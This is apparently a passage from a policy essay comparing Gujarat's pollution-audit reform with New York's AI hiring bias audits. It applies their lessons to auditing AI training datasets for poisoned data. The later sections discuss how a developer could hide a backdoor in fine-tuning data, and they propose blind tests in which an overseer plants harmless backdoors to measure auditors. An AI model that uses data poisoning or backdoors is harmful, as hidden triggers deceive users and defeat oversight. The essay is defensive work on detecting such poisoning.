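The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The best evidence is for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but when the bonus began it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the bonus is the obvious explanation.

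The evidence that the repeat measurements improved accuracy is weaker. Late in the experiment, the engineers also began checking factories still under the old system. Auditors who had recently been checked this way then reported more accurately at other old-system factories, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough. An unchecked auditor can keep the extra money, or share it with the factory, and still invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Repeat measurements are a weak deterrent if factories can still reward a lenient auditor with more work, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. They tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water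 and air.

### What Gujarat kept

The Pollution Control Board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, and introduced the first two in 2015. Software now chooses the auditors. But 3ie, which had funded the research, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the repeat measurements had still not begun. Officials were reading the auditors' reports without sending anyone to check them on site. 3ie suggests that the cause may be a lack of staff or money, or pressure from existing auditors.

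India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later reviewed 26 reports from 2017 to 2019 on power stations, refineries and other industrial sites. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, the office found mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from official inspections or automatic monitors. It also complained that the public couldn't see the reports, and concluded that the scheme was failing in its purpose. The mismatches don't prove dishonesty, because emissions vary from day to day and many of these sites were much larger than the factories in the experiment. Random repeat measurements would have helped distinguish ordinary variation from invented figures.

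In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for environmental audits nationwide. The rules require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. They require the agency in charge to monitor auditors but don't list random rechecks among its duties. They also allow auditors to accept work directly from a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. The government chose the agency in March 2026, and the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* says that application forms for auditors "will be available soon". It is therefore too early to know whether the national scheme will work.

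### New York's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. It covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, for example by scoring CVs. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

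The main calculation is

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under the law, although it may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

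The employer hires and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The auditor may have no financial stake in the result, but it still has a reason to keep its client happy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. The rules also don't stop anyone from excluding some of the historical data, provided the published report discloses the choice.

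Access is a particular problem because most employers rent their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can directly see the vendor's training data or how the software works. An auditor can compare selection rates without this access but would need it to look for poisoned data.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers during the first months of the law's enforcement. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Reports were still rare by November 2024, when Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

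Nobody can tell whether the 5% figure reflects mass disobedience. The city applies the law only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program. The first bases 60% of its decision on the program's score and 40% on an interview, so it needs an audit. The second bases 30% on the score and 70% on the interview, so it doesn't need one, though an applicant sees no difference between the two.

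An employer without a published audit may therefore be acting lawfully, because it uses no such software or gives the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor or hiding a bad result. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Although they could count the employers that had complied, they couldn't tell how many were required to.

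The same uncertainty affects the published results. Nearly all the audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8, which might mean that the software was fair or that employers with worse results kept them private. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a published audit might help someone suing for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

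### Checking the regulator

Enforcement has relied on complaints, which is a weak method when applicants don't know that software was used to assess them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

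DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Outsiders most need a regulator's help in those cases.

The comparison shows that a second review of the same companies can find much more than the first. But the 17 were only potential violations by employers, and they don't show whether the auditors calculated the published ratios correctly.

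The city has agreed to most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits and benefits if employers worry about enforcement. In April 2026, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* still described tougher enforcement as something to expect. A promise to enforce the law also doesn't show that more employers obey it.

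### How the two systems differ

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors measured | Pollutants in water and air | The same | Selection rates by race and sex |
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The employer |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The employer |
| Who rechecked the audits | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers | Nobody routinely |
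| Who decided whether the law applied | The regulator, though some factories disputed it | The same | Mostly the employer |
| Pass mark | A legal limit | A legal limit | None |

The experiment improved the audits that factories filed but didn't get more factories to file them. In each year, about 30% of the factories under the new system submitted no report, roughly the same as under the old one. Some had closed or changed their products, but others said they were exempt or took the risk of not filing. Gujarat's exemptions depended on what a factory made, how much wastewater it produced and where the water went, all of which an inspector could check. New York's depend on how an employer weighs the software's score in its decisions, which is much harder to verify.

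### Who needs an audit, and who does it

A law on dataset audits could easily repeat New York's mistake. If it covered only data that "substantially" shaped a model, a developer could decide that a supplier's 100,000 fine-tuning examples didn't count, even though that many would be more than enough to hide a backdoor. A better law would define its scope by something a regulator can check, such as the developer's revenue or the computing power used in training. Every developer above the threshold would have to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it was exempt, so failing to file would itself be a violation.

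The overseer would also choose the auditor. Choosing one would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could measure dust. If only three firms can search a trillion-word corpus, even random assignment will repeatedly pair the same auditors and developers, and an auditor may hope for consulting work later. Separating auditing from consulting, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would reduce that incentive. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor must first learn a client's complicated records, which would suit a large corpus. But longer assignments also give the auditor more of its own past opinions to defend.

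All developers could pay into a fund that pays the auditors. Otherwise, a firm that reads 4,000 documents could undercut one that replays part of the training, and the developer would have every reason to pick the cheaper audit. The fee would be hard to set. Gujarat's regulator already had a price list for taking and testing samples, but nobody has a similar list for finding poisoned data, because nobody knows how much work a good search takes.

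Gujarat's factories also knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day. A developer that knows when an audit is coming could likewise tidy its files first, so it should have to submit hashes of its training data before it learns who the auditor is or which parts the auditor will examine.

Finally, somebody has to act on the results. Gujarat's factories responded most where heavy penalties were likely, and New York has no penalty for a bad impact ratio. If an audit confirmed that training data had been poisoned, the regulator would need the power to make the developer investigate and, if necessary, retrain or withdraw the model.

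### Testing auditors with planted poison

Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because the engineers could determine how much a factory actually polluted. Nobody has an equally reliable way to detect poisoned data, so a second auditor's agreement would prove little. Most datasets may also contain no deliberate poison, so an auditor who always reported "clean" without looking could be right nearly every time.

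The overseer therefore needs cases to which it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. They thought repeat measurements were a good substitute for pollution, because it varies anyway. For poison, the overseer would have to make the changes itself:

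1. The developer submits a hash of its dataset and gives the overseer access to a copy.
2. The overseer adds harmless backdoors to the copy, or sometimes none. One might consist of 250 documents that would teach a model to answer an obscure phrase with a weather forecast.
3. An auditor searches the copy without knowing how many backdoors it contains or what they look like.
4. The overseer counts how many the auditor found and adjusts the auditor's pay.
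5. The developer trains only on the original, and the hash lets the overseer check that the planted documents are not in it.

Auditors would have to lose pay for false alarms, or they would flag everything unusual. But a flagged document that the overseer hadn't planted might be real poison, so somebody would need to investigate it before cutting the auditor's pay.

Measuring an auditor's skill would take many tests. If an auditor found 14 of 20 planted backdoors, the best estimate of its catch rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Even an auditor that found all 20 might be missing about one in seven. These figures apply only to the kinds of poison the overseer thought to plant.

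Auditors might also find the planted documents without being able to recognise poison. If the corpus came from a public archive, they could identify the overseer's additions by comparing the two. That comparison wouldn't expose an outsider's poisoned page, so the overseer would have to give auditors a copy of the archive with the same alterations, or score such finds separately.

Some detection methods need a model trained on the suspect data, so a full test would include training one on the altered copy. For a large corpus, that could cost more than the rest of the audit. The overseer would also have to stop its own staff from telling auditors what to look for. Duflo and colleagues similarly worry that their engineers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years.

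No published trial seems to have tested independent auditors by having an overseer secretly plant poisoned data in a large training corpus. Random assignment and central payment of auditors also appear untested for dataset audits.

Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution and mainly needed a reason to report it honestly. Dataset auditors may miss poisoned data even when they have every reason to be honest, so blind tests of whether they can find it should probably come before any law that relies on their opinions. A private fine-tuning dataset of about 100,000 examples would be a good place to start, since retraining a small model on it takes fairly little compute and auditors would have no public copy to compare it with.
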